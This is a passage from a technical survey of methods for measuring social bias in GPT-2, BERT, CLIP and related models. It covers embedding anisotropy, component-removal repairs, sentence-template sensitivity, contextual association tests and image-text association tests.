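Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, report a result that probably explains why a token with no meaning helps so much. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors of tokens in the first position of a text have an average similarity above .99, whatever the tokens are, compared with .62 elsewhere. A word on its own is in the first position, so its vector is almost the same as any other word's. The marker moves it to the second position. If this explanation is right, a template such as "This is ..." should bring much of the same benefit, since it also moves the stimulus away from the start.

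### Why GPT-2's vectors look so similar

The first-position effect is an extreme case of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh found anisotropy throughout GPT-2. The average similarity between two randomly chosen words was about .6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer.

High similarity doesn't ruin a test by itself. Adding a third number, 100, to each of the invented vectors used earlier gives rose = (4, 3, 100), wasp = (3, 4, 100), peace = (5, 0, 100) and ugly = (0, 5, 100). Rose's similarity rises from .8 to .9995 with peace and from .6 to .9990 with ugly. The gap shrinks from .2 to .0005, but wasp's gap shrinks by the same factor, so d doesn't change.

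The large number becomes a problem when it varies from word to word. Suppose that peace has 50 in the third place instead of 100. Rose then has a similarity of .9978 with peace and still .9990 with ugly, so it appears closer to "ugly", although the first two numbers haven't changed. A component this large can decide the result of an association test even if it has nothing to do with pleasantness.

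Cosine similarity between vectors in GPT-2's last layer depends mostly on three of their 768 components. Timkey and van Schijndel showed this by splitting each similarity into the contributions of individual components, which is possible because the formula is a sum. The three components contributed about 97% of the average similarity between random tokens and accounted for most of the differences between pairs. When the researchers removed them and recalculated, the new similarities explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones. The same test on GloVe gave 95%.

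The researchers then set individual components to zero to see what GPT-2 used them for. Zeroing the ones that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed its next-word predictions. These components responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

*VAST* finds a somewhat bigger role for the strongest directions. A simple classifier given only the 11 strongest directions in the top layer recognised grammatical sentences as well as one using the whole vector. The eight strongest directions at one word also predicted the next word's part of speech slightly better than the rest of the vector. These results are compatible with the finding that GPT-2 barely relies on these directions, since a classifier can extract information that the model hardly uses. Neither finding suggests that the directions hold the word's meaning, which is what an association test is supposed to compare.

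### The same architecture without the crowding

CLIP's text encoder shows that GPT-2's architecture doesn't necessarily cause crowding. The encoder is a smaller version of GPT-2 that also has 12 layers, but its vectors have 512 numbers instead of 768. Wolfe and Caliskan compared 10,000 words in both models, using the same sentences.

| | GPT-2 | CLIP's text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of two words, top layer | .96 | .24 |
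| Lowest average in any layer | .55 | .06 |
| Share of a vector's length in its five largest components, top layer | over 97% | 39% |
| Best agreement with valence ratings | .76 | .88 |
| Agreement in the top layer | .33 | .72 |

(Both rows on valence come from single words with the start marker.)

GPT-2 and CLIP differ mainly in their training task. CLIP would fail at matching captions with images if the captions had nearly identical vectors, while GPT-2's next-word prediction does not penalize such similarity. Still, the benefit surprisingly extends to CLIP's vectors for single words, even though training compares images only with a vector for the whole caption.

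The comparison doesn't show which part of CLIP's training matters. Wolfe and Caliskan point out that it could be learning to tell right answers from wrong ones, or the use of images. CLIP also learned from captions and GPT-2 from web pages, though the two collections have a similar number of words.

### *ML-EAT*'s results for GPT-2

*ML-EAT* ran the ten classic tests on the smallest GPT-2 model, Base, and the largest, XL, using top-layer vectors and the template "This is ...". Base has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and XL has 1.5 billion. An asterisk again marks a p-value below .05.

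| Targets (X, Y) and attributes | Base, Level 1 | XL, Level 1 | XL, Level 2, X | XL, Level 2, Y | XL pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasantness | 0.42 | 1.65* | 0.04 | −0.69* | BY-Singular |
| Instruments, weapons; pleasantness | −0.20 | 0.95* | −0.02 | −0.28 | Non-Directional |
| European, African American names (32 each); pleasantness | 0.23 | 0.91* | 0.37 | 0.24 | Non-Directional |
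| The same groups (16 names each); pleasantness (25 words) | −0.19 | 0.64* | 0.28 | 0.18 | Non-Directional |
| The same 16 names each; pleasantness (8 words) | 0.04 | 0.65* | 0.14 | −0.11 | Non-Directional |
| Male, female names; career, family | 0.08 | 1.17* | −0.81 | −1.02* | BY-Singular |
| Mathematics, arts; male, female terms | −0.17 | 0.19 | −0.57 | −0.56 | Non-Directional |
| Science, arts; male, female terms | −0.44 | 0.33 | −0.36 | −0.40 | Non-Directional |
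| Mental, physical disease; temporary, permanent | −1.20* | 1.52* | 0.75 | 0.46 | Non-Directional |
| Young, old people's names; pleasantness | −0.44 | 1.27* | 0.56 | 0.00 | Non-Directional |

In Base, all the average similarities lie between .97 and .99. Six of the ten effects point away from the human result, including the only significant one, for disease. Even flowers and insects, the easiest comparison, showed no significant difference. The results for single groups are no more reliable. Both men's and women's names are significantly associated with career words in Base, with effect sizes of about 1.3, but the similarities are .98 for career and .97 for family. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe reasonably suggest not relying on effect sizes from similarities like these.

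In GPT-2 XL the similarities are between .18 and .49, and eight of the ten effects are significant and have the same direction as in the human tests. The exceptions are the tests comparing mathematics with the arts and science with the arts. *ML-EAT* describes the XL results as consistent with those from people and from GloVe, which is true of Level 1.

This is much less true of the separate groups. Eight of the ten patterns are non-directional, and the other two come from insects (tied to unpleasant words) and women's names (tied to family). In GloVe, instruments were clearly tied to pleasant words and weapons to unpleasant ones. In XL, neither group has such a tie, and the significant score of 0.95 comes from average similarities that differ by about .01. In the disease test, both kinds of disease lean towards "permanent" in GloVe and towards "temporary" in XL, a difference that can't be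 seen from the similar Level 1 scores (1.38 in GloVe and 1.52 in XL).

The difference between Base and XL could mean that the larger model has stronger associations, or that its vectors are easier to measure with cosine similarity. The ten tests alone can't distinguish between these explanations. *ML-EAT* also used only one wording for GPT-2 (it compared prompts in CLIP), so its GPT-2 results don't show how much the scores would change with different words around the stimulus.

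### Removing the dominant directions

One way to keep a few directions from dominating the vectors is to remove them. Wolfe and Caliskan did this with a method from earlier work on GloVe and word2vec. The method subtracts the average vector from every word's vector, finds the directions in which the vectors vary most (the principal components), and removes the part of each vector that lies along the strongest few.

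Deleting eight components from the top layer of GPT-2 Base raised agreement with the valence ratings from .32 to .76. In layer 8, deleting two brought it to .87, about as high as GloVe's. The layer 8 vectors also matched human ratings of word similarity better than any earlier GPT-2 vectors, though the gain was small on one of the two best-known sets (.66 against .64).

They then reran the ten bias tests on the repaired top layer. Eight became more stereotype-congruent, meaning that the effect size moved towards the result found in people. This suggests that the small model had the associations all along and that *ML-EAT*'s erratic Base results are a failure of measurement. But some effect sizes, especially in tests with names, varied with the number of components deleted. A common rule of thumb is to delete one component for every hundred numbers in the vector, which gives seven or eight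 for GPT-2, but the theory of association tests gives no reason to think this is the right number for measuring attitudes to names.

Deleting components does not always work. Timkey and van Schijndel tried it on four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, and it brought no significant improvement in GPT-2's last layer, however many components they deleted. Standardising did work. It subtracts each component's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that no component counts for more than another. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, whereas *VAST* took one vector from one template, so whether a repair works may depend on how the vectors are extracted.

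### When cosine similarity fails

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 ways of measuring similarity on 19 models, including GPT-2, using seven sets of human-labelled sentence pairs. In ten of the models, the vectors were well spread and no other measure beat cosine similarity by a useful margin. In the other nine, a few directions dominated the vectors, and the best alternative improved the correlation with human labels by .055 on average.

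GPT-2 was the worst case, with a single coordinate holding 41% of the variance in its vectors and random pairs of sentences having an average similarity of .996. The measure that did best overall on such models ranks each vector's components by size and compares the rankings, so a very large component counts only as the largest. On GPT-2, the best alternative to cosine similarity beat it by .148.

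The share of variance in the largest coordinate had a correlation of .95 with these gains across the 19 models (.91 without GPT-2). The correlation was .69 for the average similarity of random pairs, the figure researchers usually quote for anisotropy. This fits the rose and peace example, where a large component did no harm until it began to vary. A researcher could therefore calculate the variance share in a few lines of code before running an association test and get a better warning than the average similarity provides.

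Parupudi also removed the ten strongest directions from each model. On GPT-2 this cut the alternative's advantage from .148 to .016. Removing ten random directions left it at .21, so the drop depended on which directions were removed. In the well-spread models, removing the strongest directions made cosine similarity slightly worse, so those directions held useful information in these models. Parupudi acknowledges that removing directions also removes whatever else they contain.

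Tessari and colleagues reported in 2025 that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, can work better than cosine similarity for retrieving documents. In Parupudi's tests, however, it did slightly worse than cosine similarity for both kinds of model. Those tests all concerned sentence similarity, and none measured social bias.

### Learning a direction for pleasantness

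In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) leave the vectors unchanged but compare them differently. They give a model WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words and train a classifier on the resulting vectors to find the flat boundary that separates the two sets with the widest margin. The direction perpendicular to that boundary serves as a valence axis, and a word's score is its position along that axis. Large vector components that don't help separate the two sets should get little weight.

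The researchers tested this method on five models, but not on GPT-2. The most similar model they tested was GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. In its top layer, the learned axis had a correlation of .81 with the ratings of the 399 words, compared with .56 for cosine similarity. The axis also correlated better than cosine similarity in the top layers of the other four models, but the results varied a lot, and the correlation was only .48 in RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words.

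*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) shows that the approach extends well beyond 399 words. It found a valence direction whose scores correlate at .71 with human ratings of 44,728 words. For arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), the best correlation was only .23, so a method that recovers pleasantness may do badly with other attributes. Four of the ten classic tests use other attributes, such as career and family or temporary and permanent, and agreement with valence ratings doesn't show that the method works for them.

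Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote 4,096 descriptions ending in "person", each combining one word from each of 12 pairs, such as young or old and affluent or destitute. They measured how far each word moved the vector for "person" along the valence axis. In all five models, "heterosexual" made the vector more pleasant than "homosexual" did (average effect size 0.42), and "cisgender" made it more pleasant than "transgender" did (average 0.60). Results for other pairs varied by model. "Young" was more pleasant than "old" in three models and less pleasant in two, with effect sizes from 0.50 to −0.68.

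### Does a repair reveal a bias or select for one?

The expected stereotypes may appear only because researchers tried different layers, repairs and numbers of components until some combination produced them. It is also possible that the associations were in the vectors all along and the dominant components hid them.

The defence has considerable support. *VAST* judged its repair by ratings of ordinary words, and the bias scores rose as a side effect. The components that dominate cosine similarity also have little influence on what GPT-2 predicts, so a measurement without them should be closer to what the model uses. On the learned axis, "old" scored as more pleasant than "young" in two models, and "black" as slightly more pleasant than "white" in GPT-Neo, which would be unlikely if the method were simply creating stereotypes.

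Different corrections give conflicting results on the tests that matter most. Removing components made most of GPT-2's results more consistent with stereotypes, but when Ono and colleagues applied whitening to seven models, eight race tests lost statistical significance. A researcher could therefore defend, on technical grounds, whichever correction fit their expectations about racial bias.

The way researchers validate their methods adds to the problem. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026), which replaces GPT-2's vectors with its next-word scores, counts it as a success that all ten classic tests show associations in the same direction as in humans, an improvement on *VAST*'s best results. *ML-EAT* likewise treats agreement with human tests as a point in favour of the XL results. It is sensible to expect a good method to find that flowers are associated with pleasantness more than insects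 are. With race or gender, though, the tests are meant to find out whether the model has the human bias. If researchers keep a method because it finds that bias, its results are no longer independent evidence that the bias is there.

A researcher can avoid most of this by using only non-social words to choose the layer, the treatment of split words and the repair, before looking at any names, and then reporting the social tests for neighbouring settings. The sign of a race effect is credible if it stays the same whether the repair deletes two components or twelve, but an effect that appears only when the repair deletes eight depends on that choice.

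## How sentence templates change results in language models

GPT-2 gives almost the same vector to any word in the first position of a text, so words tested on their own show very little difference. Researchers therefore usually put each stimulus into a template, a fixed sentence with a gap. The other words in the template can then affect the result. In "The wonderful ... arrived", for example, any name would pick up some of the pleasantness of "wonderful". A bleached template, such as "This is ...", is meant to avoid this by using words with very little meaning. If this works, the vector reflects only the stimulus, and any other bleached template should give the same result.

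### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT puts each word from a WEAT list into several "bleached" templates, which add little meaning of their own. For example, "Katie" becomes "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." The model turns each sentence into a single vector, and the WEAT formula compares these sentence vectors instead of word vectors.

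They tried this on seven models, including GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2, which was not tested), BERT (a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words), ELMo (an older model) and a simple average of GloVe vectors. The table gives the effect sizes for these four, with an asterisk for a p-value below .01 before any correction for the number of tests.

| Test | Input | GloVe average | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
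|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasantness | Word | 1.50* | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Sentences | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European, African American names; pleasantness | Word | 1.41* | −0.40 | 0.60* | −0.11 |
| | Sentences | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male, female names; career, family | Word | 1.81* | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | Sentences | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

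Some of the p-values make it hard to trust the results showing much less bias in the newer models than in GloVe. Mathematics and science should have similar associations with gender when each is compared with the arts, and in the GloVe average both tests gave p-values of about .00001. But BERT gave .00001 for mathematics and .14 for science, and GPT gave .89 for mathematics and .0001 for science.

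Across all the models and tests, sentences produced significant results more often than single words did, although the effects tended to be smaller. This may be partly because each word appears in several templates, which makes the lists longer, and longer lists make small p-values easier to reach. But sentences that repeat the same name, such as five about Katie, are not independent evidence about names.

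May and colleagues suggest two explanations for the uneven results. The templates may carry more meaning than they appear to and interact with the words inserted into them. Or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity for these models, which would also explain the odd results for single words. They conclude that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that a model has none.

*Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) reports a coding error in the original SEAT program, which had extracted ELMo's vectors for characters instead of words. With the error fixed, ELMo's score for flowers and insects rose from 0.42 to 1.18, and its score for career and family rose from −0.38 to 1.38. ELMo's apparent lack of bias was therefore mostly due to the error, but the error doesn't explain the strange results in BERT and GPT.

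### How the template gets into the word's vector

GPT-2 and BERT use a mechanism called attention to take account of context. In each layer, the model calculates weights for every token, which determine how much information to take from each of the other tokens. It adds a weighted mixture of that information to the token's own vector and passes the result to the next layer. A word's vector starts out representing the word alone, and by the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 it has gone through 12 rounds of mixing.

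The invented vectors from earlier show how the other words in a sentence can change the result. Rose was (4, 3), with a similarity of .8 to peace and .6 to ugly. Suppose the sentence contains "unpleasant" and attention adds (0, 2) to the vector for rose. The new vector is (4, 5), which has a similarity of .62 to peace and .78 to ugly, so the test would now count rose as closer to the unpleasant word.

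Bleached templates such as "This is" can change the effect size because they can affect different words differently. The attention weights depend on the word in the gap as well as on the template, so "This is" can shift the vectors for "Katie" and "Latisha" by different amounts. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the shifted vector, so even adding the same vector to both words can change their similarity scores by different amounts. If a template shifted every word's vector equally and the vectors kept their lengths, the effect size would stay the same, because a shift that both groups share cancels out.

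The position of the test word in the template also matters. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so in "Katie is here" the words "is here" don't affect the vector for "Katie", which is also in the uninformative first position. BERT uses the words on both sides, so the same template can provide context for "Katie" in BERT but not in GPT-2.

### The same words in four contexts

Wolfe and Caliskan tested the effect of context directly in GPT-2. As part of *VAST*, which compares a model's associations with human ratings of pleasantness, they put the same words into four kinds of sentence:

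- In the random setting, each word appeared in a sentence chosen at random from Reddit.
- In the bleached setting, every word followed "This is".
- In the matching setting, the sentence agreed with the word's human rating. A highly rated word followed "It is very pleasant to think of", and there were milder versions for words with less extreme ratings.
- In the clashing setting, the sentences were swapped, so a highly rated word followed "It is very unpleasant to think of".

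At layer 8, agreement with human ratings differed by no more than .01 among the random, bleached and clashing contexts, so calling a pleasant thing unpleasant made almost no difference. By layer 11, agreement was .77 for matching sentences, .76 for bleached, .72 for random and .55 for clashing.

The top layer was worse in every setting, with agreement between .14 and .42. Deleting the eight strongest directions, the repair described earlier, raised agreement to .85 for matching sentences, .76 for bleached, .58 for random and .54 for clashing. The repair restored the meaning of the words but did not remove the influence of the context, so the template still affects results from a repaired top layer.

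Wolfe and Caliskan used the human ratings to choose the matching sentences, so the context already indicates how people rated the word. The high score for these sentences is therefore not evidence that they measure a word better. The useful comparison is with the clashing sentences, where the context suggests the opposite rating.

The safe layer differs between models, so a researcher who switches models would need to repeat the check. In XLNet, another model that predicts text, the four settings were closest at layer 4 of 12, but in RoBERTa they already differed at the first layer.

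### Word vectors and sentence vectors in GPT-2

SEAT uses one vector for the whole sentence, which for GPT and GPT-2 is the vector of the last token. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the SEAT templates but took the vector of the inserted word, on the grounds that a sentence vector mixes in too much else. They ran both versions on two sizes of GPT-2 and also tested words without a sentence. These are some of their effect sizes for the smallest GPT-2:

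| Targets and attributes | Word alone | Sentence vector | Word's vector in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, female names; career, family | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Science, arts; male, female terms | 0.51 | −0.15 | 0.64 |
| Male, female names; competence | 1.00 | 0.52 | −0.94 |
| European, African American names; career, family | −1.34 | −0.17 | 0.47 |
| European American men's, African American women's names; pleasantness | 1.64 | −0.56 | −0.43 |

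Every row contains both positive and negative scores, although the model and word lists are the same throughout. From the competence row, a researcher could report either that GPT-2 strongly associates competence with men or that it strongly associates competence with women.

Tan and Celis point out that none of the negative effects was significant, but this isn't reassuring because the permutation test can't give a significant result for a negative effect. Every shuffle with a negative score has a mirror image with a positive score, so at least half of all shuffles score higher than any negative effect, and its p-value can't fall below .5.

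Across all their tests of GPT-2 and four other contextual models (BERT in two sizes, GPT and ELMo), at least one of the two vectors, the word's or the sentence's, gave a significant effect in 93 cases. Both did in 35 cases, only the word vector in 34, and only the sentence vector in 24. The ELMo figures come from the faulty SEAT program, but ELMo accounts for few of the significant results.

When Husse and Spitz repeated the word-vector version on GPT-2, the disease test result changed from 0.77 to −0.90, and the flower and insect test result from −0.11 to 0.74. They could attribute the differences only to the set of templates or the version of GPT-2.

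### Do bleached templates agree with each other?

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues compared templates on BERT-type models. They drew 20 random sets of ten jobs from a list of stereotypically female occupations and another 20 from a list of stereotypically male ones. They then used each template to score the sets for gender bias. If two templates are free of meaning, they should rank the sets in the same order, and their scores should correlate at close to 1.

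With BERT's sentence vector, the correlations between supposedly bleached templates were often very weak and sometimes negative. Scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words. The correlations were stronger with the word's own vector, which supports Tan and Celis's choice to use it. Delobelle and colleagues caution that attention still carries some of the context into that vector.

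This test is demanding because random sets from one list of occupations may differ only slightly in how stereotyped they are, so small disturbances can reorder them. Two templates could produce different orders and still both show that the model associates nurses with women. The result is more worrying for studies that rank models or groups by small differences than for studies that only test whether a large bias exists.

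Delobelle and colleagues also measured how far each template was from being bleached. They had the model predict the word in the gap and compared its predictions with those for "This is the ...", using relative entropy, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. "That is the ..." scored 0.70, "The ... is a person" scored 2.35, and "The ... is an engineer", which they included as an example with obvious meaning, scored 4.70. For gendered words alone, the three templates scored 0.05, 0.17 and 1.49. A researcher can therefore check how bleached a template is before running an association test.

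### Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning

Most ordinary sentences carry more meaning than "bleached" templates such as "This is a [word]." For *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh reworded templates from published bias tests by hand and had a small group of experts check the new versions. They typically changed the tense, made a verb passive or substituted a synonym. They tested RoBERTa, not GPT-2, and fine-tuned it for three of the four tasks. They calculated all four scores from the model's predictions, not its vectors.

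- **Sentiment.** The model judged whether a sentence such as "The situation makes her feel angry" was positive, and the researchers tested whether the answer depended on the person's gender. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the conclusion. Nine removed a significant difference, three created one, and one reversed its direction.
- **Inference.** The model judged whether a sentence about a worker implied the same sentence about a man or a woman. It never does, so the right answer is always "neutral". The gap between men and women in the average probability of "neutral" was 81% smaller with the reworded sentences. On a second measure, the share of "neutral" answers, changing from active to passive voice moved the gap from −0.114 to 0.175.
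- **Toxicity.** The model labelled sentences about various groups as toxic or not. A measure of how unevenly it missed toxic sentences across groups rose by 127%.
- **Hidden words.** The researchers calculated the share of personality traits that the model associated more with men than with women. For negative traits, it rose from 21% with "... is ..." to an average of 55% with the rewordings, an increase of 162%.

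Calling the 162% change an increase in bias is misleading. A share of 50% would mean no overall lean towards either gender, and the average moved from a strong association with women to close to balance. The results for individual wordings are more informative. The share of negative traits tied to men was 71% with "... was ..." and 3% with "... can be described as ...". Averaging the two gives 37%, which suggests a moderate lean towards women even though the two wordings lean in opposite directions.

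Neither "was" nor "is" gives any reason to think that a trait belongs to men, so the change in gender association has to come from the model's response to the wording, even though the two tenses differ slightly in meaning.

### Newer models

Recent studies mostly score answers from chat models because many of these models' vectors are not public. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) come closest to a template experiment in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*. They had popular open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, fill the blank with "he" or "she" in 360 sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair".

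The researchers then kept this sentence unchanged but added one before it that used a pronoun for the customer. That pronoun gives no information about the mechanic's gender. The models' choices had correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role seems, but these correlations weakened or disappeared when the sentence was added, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the models' choices.

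Kumar and colleagues used a mathematical test that separates a general shift, such as always repeating the last pronoun, from a dependence that no such shift can explain. They found the second kind in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, so the models were not simply copying the earlier pronoun. A stereotype measured with isolated sentences may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's behaviour in a longer text.

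A prompt can also reveal that a test is about gender. When researchers made this explicit in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-3-small favored "they" more where it had previously chosen "he". Llama-3.1-8B changed much less.

Chat models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the variation between wordings would occur even if the wording stayed the same. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), 10.5% of outcomes changed across three equivalent wordings, compared with 6.3% when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times. Across five wordings, the bias scores of eight models varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the models was mostly stable, and most of the changes were in the middle.

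Other results also show bias that keeps the same direction but varies in size. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in question answering, GPT-4.1-mini's score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings but was always positive. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, though some of its runs used different software. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that bias depended on context in every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1.

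Rewording a prompt can also change whether a model answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places on qualities such as their inhabitants' intelligence. When the prompt identified places by their coordinates, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals on the intelligence question from 10% to 61%. A bias score based only on the answers given would therefore cover a different set of places for each version of the scale.

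### Replacing templates with thousands of real sentences

If no single template is neutral, a researcher can use many contexts and summarise the results. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, do this with the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which works as follows:

1. Collect sentences that contain each stimulus from Reddit comments posted in 2014.
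2. Compute the vector of the stimulus in each sentence.
3. Pick one vector at random for every stimulus and calculate the usual effect size, d.
4. Repeat step 3 to get 10,000 effect sizes.
5. Combine them into a weighted average.

The last step uses a random-effects model, a method from medicine and psychology for combining studies whose true effects may differ. Here each random draw plays the part of a study:

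combined d = sum of (vᵢ × dᵢ) / sum of vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the uncertainty within draw i, and σ² measures how much the effects vary between draws. Guo and Caliskan estimate Vᵢ as the variance of the words' raw scores. In GPT-2 those scores hardly differ, so Vᵢ should be tiny compared with σ², and the combined effect should be close to a plain average.

ELMo had the largest combined effects and GPT-2 the smallest. GPT-2 scored 0.14 for flowers and insects, 0.36 for career and family, and about −0.2 on each of the three race tests. It also varied the most between contexts. Guo and Caliskan suggest that GPT-2 adapts each vector so closely to its sentence that general stereotypes become weaker.

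A simpler explanation for GPT-2's small effects is that CEAT measured pleasantness poorly in this model. It took its vectors from the top layer of the smallest GPT-2, using random Reddit sentences. In almost exactly that setting, Wolfe and Caliskan found an agreement of only .17 with human ratings of ordinary words. A measure that barely separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones will give small effects whether or not the model is biased, so these scores don't establish that GPT-2 is the least biased of the four.

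The p-values are also easy to misread. Most are below 10⁻³⁰, even for small effects. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the average is roughly a hundredth of the spread of the individual effects. If that spread were 0.5, a combined effect of 0.02 would be four standard errors from zero and highly significant. But the draws reuse the same few words, and a computer can always produce more draws. When Guo and Caliskan used 1,000 draws instead of 10,000, five tests lost significance, although no effect size changed by as much as 0.1.

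Averaging hides the contexts in which the bias is strong. A combined score near zero could come from 10,000 draws that all show no bias, or from 5,000 draws with a large effect in one direction and 5,000 with a large effect in the other. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to use the model, and only the full distribution of effects shows it.

Real sentences also add their own associations. If Reddit users mention one group's names mainly in comments about sport and another's mainly in comments about crime, attention will carry those topics into the names' vectors. CEAT then measures a mix of what GPT-2 learned in training and what people wrote on Reddit in 2014. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that the comments reflect the biases of the site's users. Using one fixed set of sentences for all the models also changed GPT-2's score on the largest race test from −0.19 to 0.09.

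Husse and Spitz compared CEAT, which uses sentences from Reddit, with the template methods on five models, including the newer OPT and BLOOM. For ELMo and BLOOM, the scores from Reddit sentences and from templates had correlations of about .75 to .86. For GPT-2, the correlation was −.03 with sentence vectors and .08 with word vectors, so its template scores did not help predict its scores on real sentences.

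### Averaging over templates

A cheaper remedy is to keep templates but use several of them and model their differences. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, did this for seven models that fill in hidden words, such as BERT and RoBERTa. They wrote six templates, including "my mother is cautious" and "people admire him because of his cautious personality", and measured how much each trait raised the probability of a male or female word. Their statistical model has three parts:

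association = effect of gender + level for this template + level for this trait word

This prevents a template that produces high scores for everyone from distorting the comparison. Sentences to which the language model assigns a higher probability also get more weight, because the same template can produce both natural and unnatural sentences. For example, BERT assigns a much lower probability to "She is a concerned person" than to "She is a considerate person".

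When Shrestha and colleagues applied the method to an earlier study of 104 nouns, the average bias rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.40. But gender explained only 6% of the variation in the scores, so they call the bias small. The original study had not reported an effect size, and its average alone would not have shown how little of the variation gender explained.

The method allows each template to have its own overall level but assumes that gender has the same effect in all of them. Seshadri and colleagues found the worst problems where this assumption fails. If one template favoured men by 0.4 and another favoured women by 0.4, the estimated effect would be about zero, and the disagreement would be counted as unexplained variation. A better version would let the effect of gender vary between templates and report by how much, though estimating that reliably would take many more than six templates.

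## Association tests on images and text in CLIP

GPT-2 accepts only text, so a test of how it represents a social group has to use words for that group, usually names, which may be rare or ambiguous. CLIP also accepts photographs. It multiplies the output of each encoder, image and text, by a separate learned matrix to project both into a shared space. A researcher can then calculate the cosine similarity between a face and a word, and use the same formula for d.

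Targets and attributes can each be images or text, which allows four kinds of test. A text-only test, such as one comparing flower names with pleasant words, uses only the text encoder. An image-only test, such as one comparing photographs of faces with photographs of pleasant and unpleasant scenes, uses only the image encoder. The two cross-modal tests use both encoders, with images as targets and text as attributes, or the reverse. CLIP's training directly optimizes only the similarities between images and texts, which are what cross-modal tests measure. Similarities between two images or two texts are by-products of that training.

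### American identity and whiteness

In 2005 the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji reported that American participants paired American symbols more easily with White faces than with Asian faces. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, adapted this research to CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP. Their photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits of 597 volunteers from the United States who stated their own race or ethnicity. One test asked which faces are closer to words for an in-group:

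1. The image encoder turns each portrait into a vector.
2. The text encoder does the same for eight "we" words (such as "our", "us" and "familiar") and eight "they" words (such as "them", "other" and "there").
3. The WEAT formula scores each face, with the "we" words as A and the "they" words as B, and turns the difference between two groups of faces into an effect size.

The groups of portraits were unequal in size, so Wolfe and Caliskan divided the difference by the spread within the groups instead of the spread of all the scores. This version of d can exceed 2, but for effects this small the two versions give nearly the same value. A positive number in the table means that White faces are relatively closer to the "we" words, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

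| White faces compared with | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 0.46* | 0.64* | 0.51* |
| Black faces | −0.01 | 0.49* | 0.34* |
| Latina and Latino faces | 0.45* | −0.49* | 0.65* |

Only the comparison with Asian faces came out the same way in all three models. CLIP showed no difference between White and Black faces, and SLIP reversed the result for Latina and Latino faces. SLIP was trained on 15 million image-text pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, which may be part of the reason.

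Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whole phrases, with one phrase as the target and two groups of portraits as the attributes. In CLIP, "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" was closer to Asian faces (d = −1.19), Latina and Latino faces (−1.41) and, slightly, Black faces (−0.22) than to White faces. "A photo of someone who is patriotic" was closer to White faces in all three comparisons (d = 0.28 to 0.62). Some of the p-values are below 10⁻²⁰, but they account only for variation between faces. Each test used a single sentence, and Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that a different prompt would change some results.

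In another experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan ranked the portraits by similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" each state. The racial make-up of CLIP's top 108 portraits for each state closely followed the census (R² = .74, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The share of Black faces correlated at .64 with the average implicit bias of White residents who had taken the IAT online, while the actual share of Black residents correlated at .60. The researchers see a possible link between the model's associations and people's attitudes, but a gap of .04 is too small to support one with only 51 data points.

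### What else is in the photograph

Photographs, like names, carry associations beyond the group they represent. In the Chicago Face Database, everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera against a white background. Photographs from the web vary much more in these respects, and the differences often correlate with the group being tested.

For *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) took four photo collections that researchers use to test for gender bias and trained classifiers to predict whether a picture showed a man or a woman from the other things in it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With only a list of the objects in the picture, the classifiers were right 71% to 81% of the time. With the person blacked out and only the background left, they were right 58% to 66% of the time. With the picture shrunk to eight by eight pixels,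 which preserves little except colour, they were right 56% to 68% of the time.

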